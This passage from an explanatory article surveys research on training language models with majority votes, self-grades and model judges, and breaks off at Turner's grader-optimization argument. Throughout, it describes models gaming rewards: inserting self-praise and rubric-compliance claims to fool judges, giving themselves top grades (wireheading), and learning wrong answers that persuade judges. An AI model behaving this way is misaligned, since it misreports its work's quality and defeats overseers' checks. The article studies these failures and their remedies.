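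Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO and averaged the results over six mathematics tests, in percent:

| Reward | Accuracy | Problems solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 25.7 | 54.8 |
| Verdicts of a language-model judge | 13.4 | 22.5 |
| Each answer's share of the votes | 27.1 | 31.6 |
| Majority vote | 33.0 | 47.1 |
| Self-certainty | 33.7 | 48.3 |
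| Co-rewarding, the best earlier method tested | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Pooled votes of two models | 37.5 | 52.8 |
| Known answers | 38.9 | 55.5 |

The paper describes the remedy as 6.2% better than the best earlier method, a relative gain equal to 2.2 points. Majority voting raised the model's average accuracy on a single attempt, but the last column shows that the share of problems it could solve at least once in eight attempts fell by nearly 8 points. The model had become more consistent but had lost some right answers that it used to reach occasionally. Pooling recovered most of that loss.

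Self-certainty did well here, although it collapsed in all of Rahman and colleagues' settings. The model here is larger and specialized in mathematics. The score also depends on when training stops if the reward rises and then collapses.

Pooling cannot remove a mistake that both models make. On questions where the pooled vote was wrong, leaving out suspect solutions reduced the average reward error only from 0.66 to 0.51. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* lists other safeguards, such as discarding uncertain votes, but notes that the rewards still depend on the model's own answers even with these safeguards.

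### Why wrong votes can still help

Training on majority votes often works better than the worked update suggests. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, after training, was more accurate on single attempts than its majority vote had been before. If training had only taught the model to repeat its most common answers, the model could not have exceeded that earlier accuracy.

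Their explanation is that a vote on one problem barely affects the model's answers to that problem. Each update sums the changes from a whole batch of problems and applies the total to the same weights. In batches of 64 to 128 problems, a problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's answers to it.

The effect of wrong votes depends on whether they push the model's weights in the same direction. If 100 wrong votes each push the weights one unit in unrelated directions, the pushes mostly cancel and the total is only about √100 = 10 units. If all 100 push in the same direction, the total is 100 units. Correct votes share a direction to some extent, because better reasoning on one problem often helps with others, so in a large batch they can outweigh many unrelated errors.

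Wilson and colleagues tested this on five Qwen and Llama models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. They measured the cosine of the angle between the majority-vote update and an update based on known answers (1 means the same direction, 0 unrelated directions and −1 opposite directions). After they corrected for the random choice of problems, the cosine was 1 within the margin of error for every model. In the first training batch of Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems. They estimate that the update for the whole batch still made right answers more likely on 82% of those problems.

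They also corrupted the rewards based on known answers for Qwen3-1.7B-Base. Flipping 20% of the rewards at random left the direction unchanged. When they instead flipped the same share by choosing the longest correct solutions and the shortest incorrect ones, the cosine fell to 0.29, and it was negative when they flipped about 30%.

This helps explain why other rewards do worse. A reward for confidence favours the same kind of text on every problem, so its errors point in similar directions across problems. The cosine for self-certainty was 0.90 on this model. With an adjustment for length it was 0.97, but only 0.76 to 0.79 on the two Llama models. Rewarding each answer in proportion to its votes also favours common answers on every problem. In the worked update, that rule has a smaller average error than the majority vote (about 0.6 versus 0.875), yet it produced a less accurate model in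 Tan and colleagues' experiment.

The comparison of update directions leaves out problems where the solutions were all right or all wrong, because training on known answers produces no update there. But when the solutions are all wrong and their answers are not all the same, training on the majority vote still produces an update. A stock answer could win with only a few votes on these problems, so the measurements may miss some of the most important errors.

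Training on majority votes can also produce a different final model from training on known answers, even if both push the model in the same direction at each step. Wilson and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with each method for 20 steps of 256 problems, then tested it on 500 others. Accuracy on single attempts rose by 24 points with majority-vote training and 26 with known answers. When the model's answer was instead chosen by a vote among 64 solutions, accuracy rose by less than 3 points with majority-vote training and about 10 with known answers. Majority-vote training had mostly taught the model to give its favoured answer more reliably. However, of the 134 hardest test problems, 66 had a wrong majority answer at the start, and 13 of those had a correct one by step 20, about three times as many as chance would explain.

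Rewarding unchecked majority answers also seems to do some harm in other experiments. *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a vote to propose an answer and a formal proof to check it. When the check failed, rewarding the majority answer anyway lowered results by an average of 4.8 points compared with giving no reward.

Wilson and colleagues found that fixed votes, taken in advance from the original model, were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced much less of the useful update. Shafayat and colleagues had reported similar accuracy with both, and greater stability with fixed votes. Shafayat's group measured results over a long training run, where protection from collapse may make up for weaker updates.

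Wilson and colleagues may also have stopped training too early to see any collapse. Their 20 steps of 256 problems covered 5,120 problems, while the peak on DAPO came after about 6,400 to 9,600, though the comparison is rough because the models differ. Wilson and colleagues report that their model's output became much more random after step 15, but they did not analyse this. Their training run also used only a Qwen model, and Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness.

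Batch size may also matter. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the shared direction began to dominate at roughly 40 to 50 problems per batch, and Shafayat and colleagues used 16. But once a constant answer starts winning votes, training pushes the model towards that answer on every problem, and larger batches would not cancel that push. Even before that stage, the errors that Wilson and colleagues measured from step 3 to step 11 accumulated slightly faster than unrelated errors would have.

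## Letting a model set its own reward

In majority-vote training, a useless answer earns the full reward only if the model's other answers agree with it. A developer could remove that condition by using the grade the model gives its own work as the reward.

Models can also get undeserved rewards in less direct ways. A model may give a wrong answer that the judge accepts, as in Zhou's experiments. It may also add text that raises the judge's score without improving the answer, such as a closing line that says every requirement has been met.

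*Wireheading* means raising a reward by controlling how it is measured instead of doing the task. The word goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in the brain's pleasure centres stimulated themselves compulsively instead of seeking food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2026) treats it as a special kind of reward hacking. In other kinds, the measurement works as designed but captures the developer's goal poorly.

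A model is wireheading in this sense if it writes its own grade to get a higher reward, but not if its wrong answer fools a judge. Self-praise is harder to classify. Africa and Ting call an action task-focused if it affects the reward only through the state it brings about. If that state includes all the text the judge reads, self-praise is part of the work and the judge has graded it badly. If the state is only how good the answer is, self-praise is wireheading, but so is any wrong answer that reads convincingly. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues group manipulating a judge with exploiting its blind spots and put tampering with tests, logs or reward signals in a separate category, so under their scheme self-praise is not wireheading.

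### Praise aimed at the judge

*Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, predicts how a computer will respond to an action, such as what a terminal will print after a command. During training, a language model judged its predictions on five qualities, including format and factual accuracy. Qwen-AgentWorld learned to insert self-praise, such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated", and to repeat key terms from the judge's instructions. Both raised the score without making the predictions more accurate.

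The developers made three changes. For some of the data, a program now checks the prediction and supplies a reward that wording can't influence. This reward is mixed with the judge's scores in a ratio of one to nine. The judge's instructions also require an exact match wherever only one output is possible, so praise can't raise the score there. Finally, the judge sees only the prediction, which the model marks with tags, and not the reasoning before it. This last change keeps the judge from seeing praise in the reasoning, but the phrases the developers describe were inside the predictions, where only the first two changes help. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions earlier work in which models wrote long self-evaluations to fool the judge, and the researchers proposed adding grading criteria aimed at this behaviour.

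*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such claims can raise a model's reward. Small Qwen2.5 models were trained on science questions, and a larger model, Qwen3-32B, checked each answer against a list of criteria that the trained model could not see. In one version, the model first learned to imitate answers written by another large model that could see the criteria. After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, 75.2% of its answers mentioned the criteria or vouched for their own correctness, structure or length.

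One question asked for a derivation in statistical physics. The model replied that the derivation was presented, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that "the response meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. A differently trained model's answer, which contained actual formulas, scored 0.648.

The researchers then told the same judge to regrade the flagged answers without giving credit for such claims alone. The average score over all answers fell from 0.830 to 0.404. Since about a quarter of the answers kept their old scores, the flagged ones must have lost about 0.57 on average.

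The differently trained model had learned from its own drafts, using the larger model's word-by-word probabilities, and only 1.7% of its answers contained such claims. Its average score barely changed, from 0.894 to 0.889. The judge regraded too few honest answers to show whether the stricter instruction is fair to them.

The researchers suspect that the imitated answers already contained some claims of compliance and that reinforcement learning then amplified them. The model that wrote those answers was told to maximize the score without mentioning the criteria.

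But a model can learn to praise itself without seeing examples of self-praise. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) deliberately biased a judge towards self-praise. They trained Qwen3-4B on the judge's ordinary score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a second judge detected explicit self-praise. The model began to exploit the bonus after about 478 training steps on instruction-following tasks and 460 on medical ones. It began to exploit a similar bonus for particular words much sooner, after 116 and 91 steps respectively.

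Self-praise probably took longer because good answers seldom contained it. In the first 60 steps, the odds that a successful answer contained it were only a little over half the odds for an unsuccessful one, so training for quality discouraged it. A developer who stopped a trial run after 400 steps would have seen no sign of the problem.

The exploitation did real damage:

| Test | Before training | Trained without the bonus | Trained with the self-praise bonus |
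|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 42.8 | 47.4 | 36.1 |
| IFBench (following instructions) | 31.7 | 33.3 | 23.7 |

The experiment shows that ordinary reward optimization can find such a weakness and that answers get worse when it does. Because the researchers introduced the weakness themselves, the experiment doesn't measure how common such weaknesses are.

In both of these experiments the judge was a separate model. Something similar happened when a model judged itself. Late in Rentschler and Roberts's long training run, some of the model's solutions included claims that their answers were correct.

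### When the grade is the reward

A model that doesn't grade its own work can still have more control over its reward than self-praise would give it. In *Think-with-Rubrics* (2026), the model writes its own criteria before it answers, and part of its reward depends on whether the answer meets them. The paper warns that a model could write a few trivial criteria and satisfy them all, so its method also rewards the model for meeting criteria from an outside collection.

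Africa and Ting removed the remaining obstacles. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on three tasks: deciding whether a film review was positive, single-digit arithmetic, and summarizing a news article in one sentence. Each run lasted 500 rounds and cycled through 100 examples. They compared three arrangements, with these results for the summaries:

| Source of the reward | Does the model grade itself? | Average grade minus accuracy |
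|---|---|---|
| Outside score | No | – |
| Outside score | Yes, but the grade has no effect | about 0.55 |
| The model's own grade | Yes | about 0.92 |

When Llama's own grade was the reward, the reward rose to nearly 1 while accuracy stayed at about 0.05. With the outside reward, accuracy reached about 0.20.

The second and third arrangements use the same prompts and differ only in whether the grade is the reward, so making it the reward caused the increase from 0.55 to 0.92. Higher grades explain only part of that increase. If accuracy was also about 0.20 when the grade had no effect, the average grade there was about 0.75, compared with about 0.97 when it was the reward. Higher grades would then account for about 0.22 of the increase, and worse summaries for the other 0.15.

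The 0.55 figure is harder to interpret because "accuracy" on the summaries is a ROUGE score, which measures how many words or phrases a summary shares with a reference version. A good summary that uses different words can score far below 1, so a model that gives it a high grade isn't necessarily overconfident. On arithmetic and film reviews, where answers are either right or wrong, grades that had no effect were close to accuracy or below it.

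Inflation was also much smaller on film reviews, at about 0.20, even when the grade was the reward. Africa and Ting suggest that a sure reward is more attractive on ambiguous tasks, where a model can expect to earn less from honest work. A limit on possible inflation may explain much of the difference. As in Zhou's experiment, inflation cannot exceed 1 minus accuracy, so a model that classifies most reviews correctly has little room to overrate itself.

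Mistral kept an accuracy of 0.75 on arithmetic while still inflating its grades, whereas Llama mostly abandoned the tasks.

### Why the top grade always wins

Africa and Ting prove that under certain assumptions, a model that sets its own reward can never do better than to give itself the top grade. Suppose that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that the model acts in round after round. A reward one round from now is worth γ times as much as the same reward today, where γ is at least 0 and less than 1. The proof assumes that:

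- writing the top grade always earns a reward of 1;
- honest work earns at most r on average, where r is less than 1;
- the model can always write the top grade, whatever it has done before.

A model that gives itself the top grade in every round collects

1 + γ + γ² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − γ).

No strategy can collect more, because no round pays more than 1.

Now suppose the model works honestly in the first round. It earns at most r in that round. From the second round on, it can at best collect the same maximum as before, but one round late, which makes it worth γ ÷ (1 − γ). Its total is therefore at most

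r + γ ÷ (1 − γ).

The maximum total, 1 ÷ (1 − γ), equals 1 + γ ÷ (1 − γ). The top grade therefore gives a total at least 1 − r higher than honest work does, and 1 − r is more than 0. If γ is 0.9 and honest work earns r = 0.8, the top grade gives a total of 10 and honest work gives at most 9.8.

The result is the same however much weight the model gives to future rewards. Honest work now would be worth the effort only if it raised later rewards, but those rewards are already at their maximum.

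The assumptions are strong, and a developer can break them. If someone checks a quarter of the grades at random and gives any undeserved top grade zero reward, the average reward for cheating drops to 0.75, so honest work with a reward of 0.8 becomes the better choice.

The lemma also doesn't show whether the model will neglect the task. When the grade is the whole reward, a good summary and nonsense earn the same if both get the top grade. Mistral's arithmetic results are consistent with this. Africa and Ting suggest that a capable model may treat solving the task and inflating the grade as additive rewards, but a correct answer adds no reward once the grade is at its maximum.

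### What the word "wireheading" adds

The lemma identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward. It doesn't show that a model understands this, and the training method doesn't require the model to. Suppose a model writes a grade of 1 half the time and 0.6 the other half. The average reward is 0.8, so an output graded 1 has an advantage of +0.2 and an output graded 0.6 has an advantage of −0.2. The update makes grades of 1 more likely and grades of 0.6 less likely. After enough updates, the model nearly always writes 1. The same procedure would have trained the model to write "blue" if the developer had rewarded that word instead.

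The prompts were the same whether or not the grade determined the reward, so the difference in behaviour came from the training updates. The experiment cannot show whether each model learned that its grade determines its reward or only acquired a habit of writing high grades.

The same mechanism might explain why Mistral stayed accurate. Each update applied to both the answer and the grade, so answers followed by high grades also became more likely. If Mistral at first graded correct sums higher than wrong ones, the updates would have favoured correct sums. Once almost every grade was 1, all advantages would have been close to 0, so the updates would have stopped favouring any kind of answer.

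Most self-rewarding methods don't reinforce the grade in this way. In Yuan and colleagues' loop, the grades decided which answers to train on, but each round trained the model only on the answers. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* did train the model on its own judgments, and its scores rose even for answers that had not changed.

"Wireheading" is a fair description of this set-up because the output that training reinforces is also the measurement. The word is useful because it points to a different remedy. Africa and Ting note that wireheading calls for a system in which the model cannot control its reward, whereas other reward hacking calls for a better measure of the task. A more detailed grading rubric would not have helped here, because the model could still have given itself the top grade.

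The word is misleading if it suggests that the model wanted the reward, as the rats presumably wanted the stimulation. Turner's argument depends on the difference between being shaped by a reward and seeking it. One test would be to tell a trained model that low grades now earn the reward. A model that had only formed a habit would probably keep giving high grades, while one that sought reward would switch to low ones.

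Africa and Ting warn that taking the grade out of the reward may not stop a model from inflating its grades if it has information about how they are used. A self-evaluation can affect whether people trust a model, whether a company deploys it and which outputs go into later training. A model whose goals include influencing any of these could inflate its grades without being rewarded for it. Africa and Ting did not test this, and their experiment used only two small models.

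Such inflation would be hard to distinguish from ordinary overconfidence, since both produce high grades that earn no reward. A developer could ask the model to grade the same answer several times, changing only what the prompt says the grade will be used for. If the model is only overconfident, its grade should stay about the same.

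## What makes a model's judgment independent of its output

A model that grades its own answer has the same weights as when it wrote the answer, so it has no new knowledge to draw on. Its verdict can still be informative if checking the answer is easier than finding it, or if the model uses more computation to judge the answer than it did to generate it. Even then, the more easily the model accepts wrong answers that look right, the less a developer can rely on its verdict.

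### Measuring what a judge adds

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned the generation-verification gap into something researchers can measure. For a generator f and a judge g,

gap(f, g) = J(f filtered by g) − J(f),

where J is the average quality of the answers. The filter can drop answers that score too low or give high-scoring ones more weight.

Suppose a model writes 100 answers to a question and 20 are correct. The judge accepts 18 of the correct answers and 32 of the 80 wrong ones. Of the 50 accepted answers, 36% are correct, compared with 20% of all 100, so the gap is 16 percentage points. If the judge had instead accepted 90% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, 20% of the accepted answers would be correct and the gap would be zero.

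Song and colleagues measured how much accuracy changes when a model's answers are filtered by its own verdicts. They tested models with up to 72 billion parameters and sampled 128 answers to each question. On trivia questions, the largest Qwen2 model was right 41% of the time, and filtering changed this by less than one point. The three smaller Qwen2 models gained just as little. To check who won an election, a model has to know who won, and a model that knows would usually have answered correctly in the first place.

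A sudoku is easier to check than to solve, because solving it takes search and checking it only means looking for repeated numbers. On 288 small puzzles (4 by 4), the 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8%, and filtering raised this by 17 points. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 2.1% and gained nothing. So when a task is easy to check in principle, filtering helps only if the model can do the checking. Song and colleagues suspect that most models' training text included examples of checking mathematics, but not sudoku.

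When one model generated the answers and another judged them, the gap grew with the judge's capability and shrank with the generator's, because a stronger generator makes mistakes that are harder to spot. When Qwen1.5 models trained on their own filtered answers to school mathematics problems, the gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, whatever the model's size.

### Sharpening

Self-training can improve a model even though it can't create information the model lacks. Huang, Block and colleagues (2024) propose in *Self-Improvement in Language Models* that a model contains knowledge it has trouble using when it writes, and that self-training makes this knowledge easier to reach by shifting probability towards answers the model already rates highly. They call this *sharpening*. The rating can be a judge's verdict, but their theory mostly uses a simpler one, the logarithm of the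 probability the model gives to the whole answer.

A model can fail to write the answer to which it assigns the highest probability because it writes one fragment at a time. Suppose it starts an answer with A 60% of the time and with B 40% of the time. After A there are three equally likely continuations, so each complete answer has a probability of 20%. After B there is only one, so that answer has a probability of 40%. A model that always picks the most likely next fragment starts with A and misses the most probable answer. With long answers, finding the most probable one can take an impractical amount of computation, while scoring a given answer is easy.

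Sharpening has a simple form when the model trains on this reward with the usual KL brake. The best achievable distribution is

new probability ∝ (old probability)^(1 + 1/β),

where β is the price of moving away from the original model. If β is 1, every probability is squared and then rescaled so that they add up to 1. Three answers with probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10% end up at about 78%, 20% and 2%. This helps if the first answer is right and hurts if it is wrong, which is the same condition that decides whether a majority vote is reliable.

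Huang and colleagues tested the idea by sampling 50 answers to each question and keeping the most probable one. Across seven models and six tasks, this often worked better than picking the most likely token at every step, and training on the selected answers also improved performance.

Sharpening also reduces variety. In Song and colleagues' experiments, self-training made models more likely to produce at least one right answer in a few attempts, but less likely to do so in many attempts. Song and colleagues suggest that the models could not recognize rare correct answers, so training made those answers rarer still. Tan and colleagues' majority-vote results show a similar loss, with fewer problems solved at least once in eight attempts.

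### Committing to an answer first

If a model can recognize a correct answer, its judgment may still fail when it sees a convincing wrong one. Zhou tested this on the arithmetic answers that Qwen3-4B gave after training on its own verdicts, which had made its wrong answers more persuasive. The judge was the same model under four procedures:

| What the judge does | Wrong answers accepted | Test questions |
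|---|---|---|
| Scores the answer it is shown | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scores it after an instruction to recompute and to reject if uncertain | 71.9% | 128 |
| Writes its own answer first, then compares | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solves the problem without seeing the answer | 1.0% | 1,319 |

In the last two procedures, the judge accepts an answer only if it matches the judge's own. The 1.2% figure probably represents a single wrong answer, but the larger test without the answer in view gives nearly the same result. That judge also accepted 97% of correct answers, so it was not rejecting everything.

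The low rates follow from the rule. A judge that requires a match accepts a wrong answer only if it has made the same mistake itself. For questions that the generator got wrong,

false-positive rate = P(judge's answer matches the wrong answer) ≤ P(judge's answer is wrong) = 1 − judge's accuracy.

The judge solved 93% of the problems when working alone, so the limit is about 7%. The measured rate is lower because most of the judge's mistakes differed from the generator's.

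A developer can use the judge's accuracy when it works alone to calculate the largest share of wrong answers it could accept. This assumes that the answer the judge is shown doesn't affect its own. If the judge copies the shown answer, its accuracy drops and the limit rises. Zhou uses this to test independence. A judge that solved the problem on its own and compared the results could accept at most about 7% of wrong answers, but the judge told to recompute accepted 71.9%. Either the shown answer influenced its solution or it never properly solved the problem.

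Zhou also uses the excess to calculate the minimum amount of information that passed from the shown answer to the judge's own answer. An excess Δ of 0.719 − 0.07 = 0.649 gives a minimum of 2Δ² = 0.84 nats, or 1.2 bits. This figure applies only if the judge solved the problem and compared its answer with the one shown, as it was prompted to do.

Zhou concludes that the decisive factor is whether the judge commits to an answer first. But the third procedure differs from the second in two ways: the judge writes its answer first, and acceptance depends on a match with that answer instead of on the judge's score. A judge that wrote its own answer but could still award any score might be easier to fool.

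The method also prevented score inflation when used as a training reward. Qwen3-4B was trained for two rounds on verdicts from a judge that first solved each problem without seeing the model's answer. Over three runs, the judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy stayed roughly flat, as it had in most of these experiments.

In two runs, training Gemma 3 12B on its own verdicts inflated its pass rate. When Qwen3-4B scored the answers from these runs directly, it accepted 62% and 64% of the wrong ones, but it accepted at most 1% when it had to solve the problems itself. The judge and the answers were the same with both methods, so neither can explain the difference.

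### Where committing first gives less protection

In these experiments the judge solved problems with 93% accuracy, compared with about 20% for the generator, because Zhou had stopped the generator from reasoning. A developer with such a judge could use its answers instead of the generator's. The harder case is a model whose output is already the best it can produce.

The accuracy in the bound is then the judge's accuracy on questions that the same model has just got wrong, which may be far below its average. Suppose a model solves 70% of problems overall, but only 20% of those it failed the first time. Under the bound, it could accept up to 80% of its wrong answers. The actual share depends on how often it repeats a mistake. Requiring two answers to match is close to a majority vote with two samples, so the judge accepts a misconception that appears in both. If training also updates the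 judge, both roles could gradually converge on the same stock answer, as happened in majority-vote training. Zhou's two rounds were too few to rule this out.

Programs raise a different problem, because two correct programs seldom have the same text. The judge therefore has to commit to an outline of its solution and then decide whether the program is correct, and the bound no longer strictly applies. Zhou tested this on the programs from the earlier best-of-16 experiment, measuring how far the judge's pass rate for the chosen programs exceeded their real success rate:

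| Judge | Scores the program directly | Commits to its own solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.38 | 0.23 |

Committing to its own solution first made the smallest judge slightly worse, because most of its solutions were wrong. A judge with 14 billion parameters showed no clear further gain, and its excess was also about 0.23. Results were similar when the judge had to write a complete program instead of an outline.

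Essays and advice have no final answer to match. Before reading an essay, a judge could commit to criteria or to a list of points that a good essay should make. Zhou leaves such extensions to future work. Committing first would stop the judge from adapting its standard to whatever the essay does well. The judge would still have to decide whether the essay meets the standard, and persuasive writing could influence that decision.

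### Larger judges and judges from other families

Other remedies, such as separating the judge's conversation history from the generator's or freezing the judge's weights, still have it score the answer it is shown, so they don't help if that answer is misleading. Zhou's frozen copy of Qwen3-4B accepted misleading answers, and larger versions did no better. A frozen Qwen3-8B went from accepting 44% of its generator's wrong answers to accepting 93%.

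A different model might not have the same weaknesses. Zhou gave the answers of the 4-billion-parameter generator to several other judges, none of which had taken part in the training:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | Wrong answers accepted, after training | Acceptance of correct answers minus acceptance of wrong ones, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B (the generator's own model) | 65% | 91% | 31 → 6 |
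| Qwen3-8B | 59% | 83% | 36 → 10 |
| Qwen3-14B | 57% | 77% | 38 → 17 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% | 27 → 8 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% | 21 → 5 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma, all accepting | 44% | 55% | 31 → 9 |

Although the generator had trained only on its own model's verdicts, every judge accepted its wrong answers more often after training. The larger Qwen judges accepted fewer of them, but even the largest accepted three-quarters. Llama accepted the fewest wrong answers of any single judge, but it also rejected more correct ones after the generator's training, so it could barely tell the two apart. When Llama's verdicts were used as the training reward for a Qwen generator, the pass rate still exceeded accuracy by 40 points.

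These judges are all small, so the table can't show how a much stronger model would do. *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, a survey by Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), reports that a language model's ability to judge is closely related to its ability to reason, especially in mathematics and programming. That fits Simonds and colleagues' finding that GPT-4o was harder to exploit than small judges. But a stronger judge is a lasting solution only if it remains stronger than the generator, and a developer has no stronger model to judge its best one. Liu and colleagues also warn that a judge's accuracy on a fixed test may not predict how well it performs when a system uses its scores to select answers or for training.

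### Why a panel doesn't cancel the errors

The panel in the last row of the table has judges from three companies and accepts an answer only if all three do. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in its best run, and an average of 65% over three runs.

This is partly because each judge was so lenient. If their errors had been unrelated, the panel would still have accepted 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918 = 47% of the wrong answers. Shared errors added the other 8 points. They mattered more in a programming test where the judges were stricter. Three judges unanimously accepted 16% of the wrong programs, compared with about 7% if their errors had been unrelated.

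Zhou's proof explains the shared part. Let s be how plausible a wrong answer looks, and let qᵢ(s) be the probability that judge i accepts it. If every qᵢ rises with s, and the judges' decisions are otherwise independent, then

average of [q₁(s) × q₂(s) × q₃(s)] ≥ average of q₁(s) × average of q₂(s) × average of q₃(s).

Suppose half of the wrong answers look plausible, and each of three judges accepts 90% of those and 10% of the others, or 50% of wrong answers overall. If the judges err independently within each group, all three accept 72.9% of the plausible answers and 0.1% of the others, which is 36.5% of all wrong answers. If their errors were independent across all wrong answers, they would all accept only 0.5³ = 12.5%. If training makes every wrong answer look plausible, all three judges accept 72.9% of them.

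A similar result holds for majority votes, average scores and any other rule under which one more acceptance never changes the panel's verdict from accept to reject. Under any of these rules, making wrong answers more plausible can't lower the panel's false-positive rate.

The proof assumes that all the judges respond to the same quality in the same direction. Żatuchin's finding that five models all favored GPT-4's product descriptions suggests that this can be roughly true in practice. The argument fails if one judge marks down the confident tone that the others reward, or checks something that they ignore. Even where the proof applies, a panel can still be useful, because a panel that accepts an answer only when every judge does never accepts more wrong answers than its strictest member.

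Combining verdicts can help when no model is being optimized against them. Song and colleagues kept only the answers that passed three different grading prompts given to the same model. For Qwen2-72B, this raised the gap to 3.7 points, from 2.5 with the best single prompt. Zhou's panel judged answers that training had made more persuasive, and it did even worse when its unanimous verdict became the reward. With that reward, the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by Qwen3-14B, which was not on the panel, rose from 56% to 85%, so the generator had apparently learned to convince judges in general.

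Outside checks break the assumption most directly. A test that runs a program will fail it for a wrong result, however clean the code looks, if the test covers the fault. Checking against a known answer does the same in mathematics, and even a small share of known answers kept Rentschler and Roberts's training stable. Most developers who rely on self-judgment do so because such checks are scarce, and two large systems from 2025 show how developers can get more use out of the few they have.

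### A judge trained to find faults in proofs

A mathematical proof has no single final answer to compare, so *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge trained on experts' scores. The researchers collected 17,503 contest problems and had a model write proofs. Mathematical experts then scored a sample of the proofs as complete (1), sound with minor errors (0.5) or fundamentally flawed (0), which provided information that the model couldn't supply. The judge learned to list a proof's faults and predict the expert's score, with a reward of 1 minus the difference between its prediction and that score.

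A judge can earn this reward by predicting the right score for a flawed proof while inventing the faults. The researchers therefore had experts grade the judge's analyses, and used these grades to train a second judge, which checks whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. They then multiplied the first judge's reward by the second judge's grade. After this change, the average grade the second judge gave the analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96.

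The generator showed the weakness that Zhou describes. When it wrote a proof and assessed it in the same reply, it tended to claim that the proof was correct even when the separate judge easily found flaws. The remedy was to reward accurate self-assessment:

reward = 0.76 × judge's score for the proof + 0.24 × accuracy of the self-assessment × quality of the analysis.

Accuracy is again 1 minus the difference between the scores. If the analysis is otherwise perfect, the rewards are:

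| Judge's score for the proof | Generator's score for its own proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

In Africa and Ting's experiment, the model always did best by giving itself the top grade. Here, a false claim gets no reward, and admitting a failure gets some, though far less than a good proof. But the reward doesn't train the generator to express doubt. If the judge has a 60% chance of scoring a proof 1 and a 40% chance of scoring it 0, claiming 1 gets a higher reward on average than claiming 0.5. Honesty is also measured against the judge's score, so if the judge misses a flaw, the generator gets the full reward for missing it too.

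To keep the judge ahead of the generator, the researchers kept retraining it on new proofs. A program collected many analyses of each proof and had the second judge check the reported faults. A proof received the lowest reported score if the second judge confirmed enough of the analyses giving that score, and a 1 if it confirmed none of the reported faults. Unclear cases went to experts or were discarded. This process replaced human labelling entirely in the last two rounds, and DeepSeek says the labels agreed well with experts' judgments.

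The method works because faults are easier to check than to find, and because repeated searches are more likely to find them. If each of 64 independent analyses has a 10% chance of noticing a flaw, all of them will miss it only about 0.1% of the time. But if the model has a misconception that hides the flaw completely, all 64 will always miss it. The generator and judge are closely related here, since each new generator starts from the judge's weights.

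The system's proofs for 31 difficult olympiad problems scored higher after up to seven rounds of revision, but its own trained judge did the scoring. The contest results are stronger evidence because human experts marked them. Working with up to 64 proofs at a time and 64 analyses of each, the final model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates. On problems that it didn't fully solve, it usually identified the real faults in its proofs. DeepSeek-V4 also judges its own work, but on tasks where experts may agree less than they do about proofs.

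### A judge for open-ended answers

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (Moonshot AI, 2025) describes how a model judges its own answers on tasks such as creative writing, where even experts can't settle which answer is right. The model first learns to judge from human and other preference data. It then compares its answers in pairs and ranks them, using general criteria (such as clarity), rules against known tricks, and criteria that people wrote for particular tasks.

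As a safeguard, Moonshot keeps training the judge on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming, while the generator trains. Moonshot says that this grounds the judge's more subjective verdicts in verifiable data. The judge gets regular outside corrections based on the current generator's answers, so they can cover new kinds of mistakes. It is less certain that skill at spotting a wrong calculation carries over to judging a story. Song and colleagues' results on sudoku and trivia show that the same model can add a lot as a judge on one task and almost nothing on another.

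Two of the rules forbid an answer from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why it is a good answer. The second rule would penalize the kind of claim that Qwen-AgentWorld learned to insert. But the report acknowledges that the judge may prefer confident answers even when a question calls for caution, because the rules also discourage phrases such as "I might be wrong" and the criteria favour direct answers. Corrections from mathematics problems are unlikely to fix this, because a correct solution can safely sound certain.

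The resulting model ranked fifth overall on LMSYS Arena, a public leaderboard, in July 2025, based on more than 3,000 blind votes by people. Those votes reflect all of its training, so they don't show how much the self-judging contributed. Voters may also favor confident answers, as the judge does. Moonshot has since released the successors *Kimi K2.5* (2026) and *Kimi K3* (2026), so it may no longer design its judge the way it did for K2.

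## The argument against aiming an agent at evaluations

Committing to an answer first, adding outside checks and training a judge on experts' scores all make a judge harder to fool. Alex Turner argued in 2022 that nobody should build an agent that behaves well only as long as it can't fool its judge. He was writing about capable future agents that make plans, not about language models that grade their own answers, and he relied on thought experiments instead of data.

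Turner starts from a common kind of proposal in AI alignment, in which an *actor* proposes plans and a *grader* evaluates them. If the designers want diamonds, the grader estimates how many diamonds each plan would produce, and training gives the actor the motive of finding plans that the grader rates highly. Turner calls this *grader-optimization*. His case against it has four premises:

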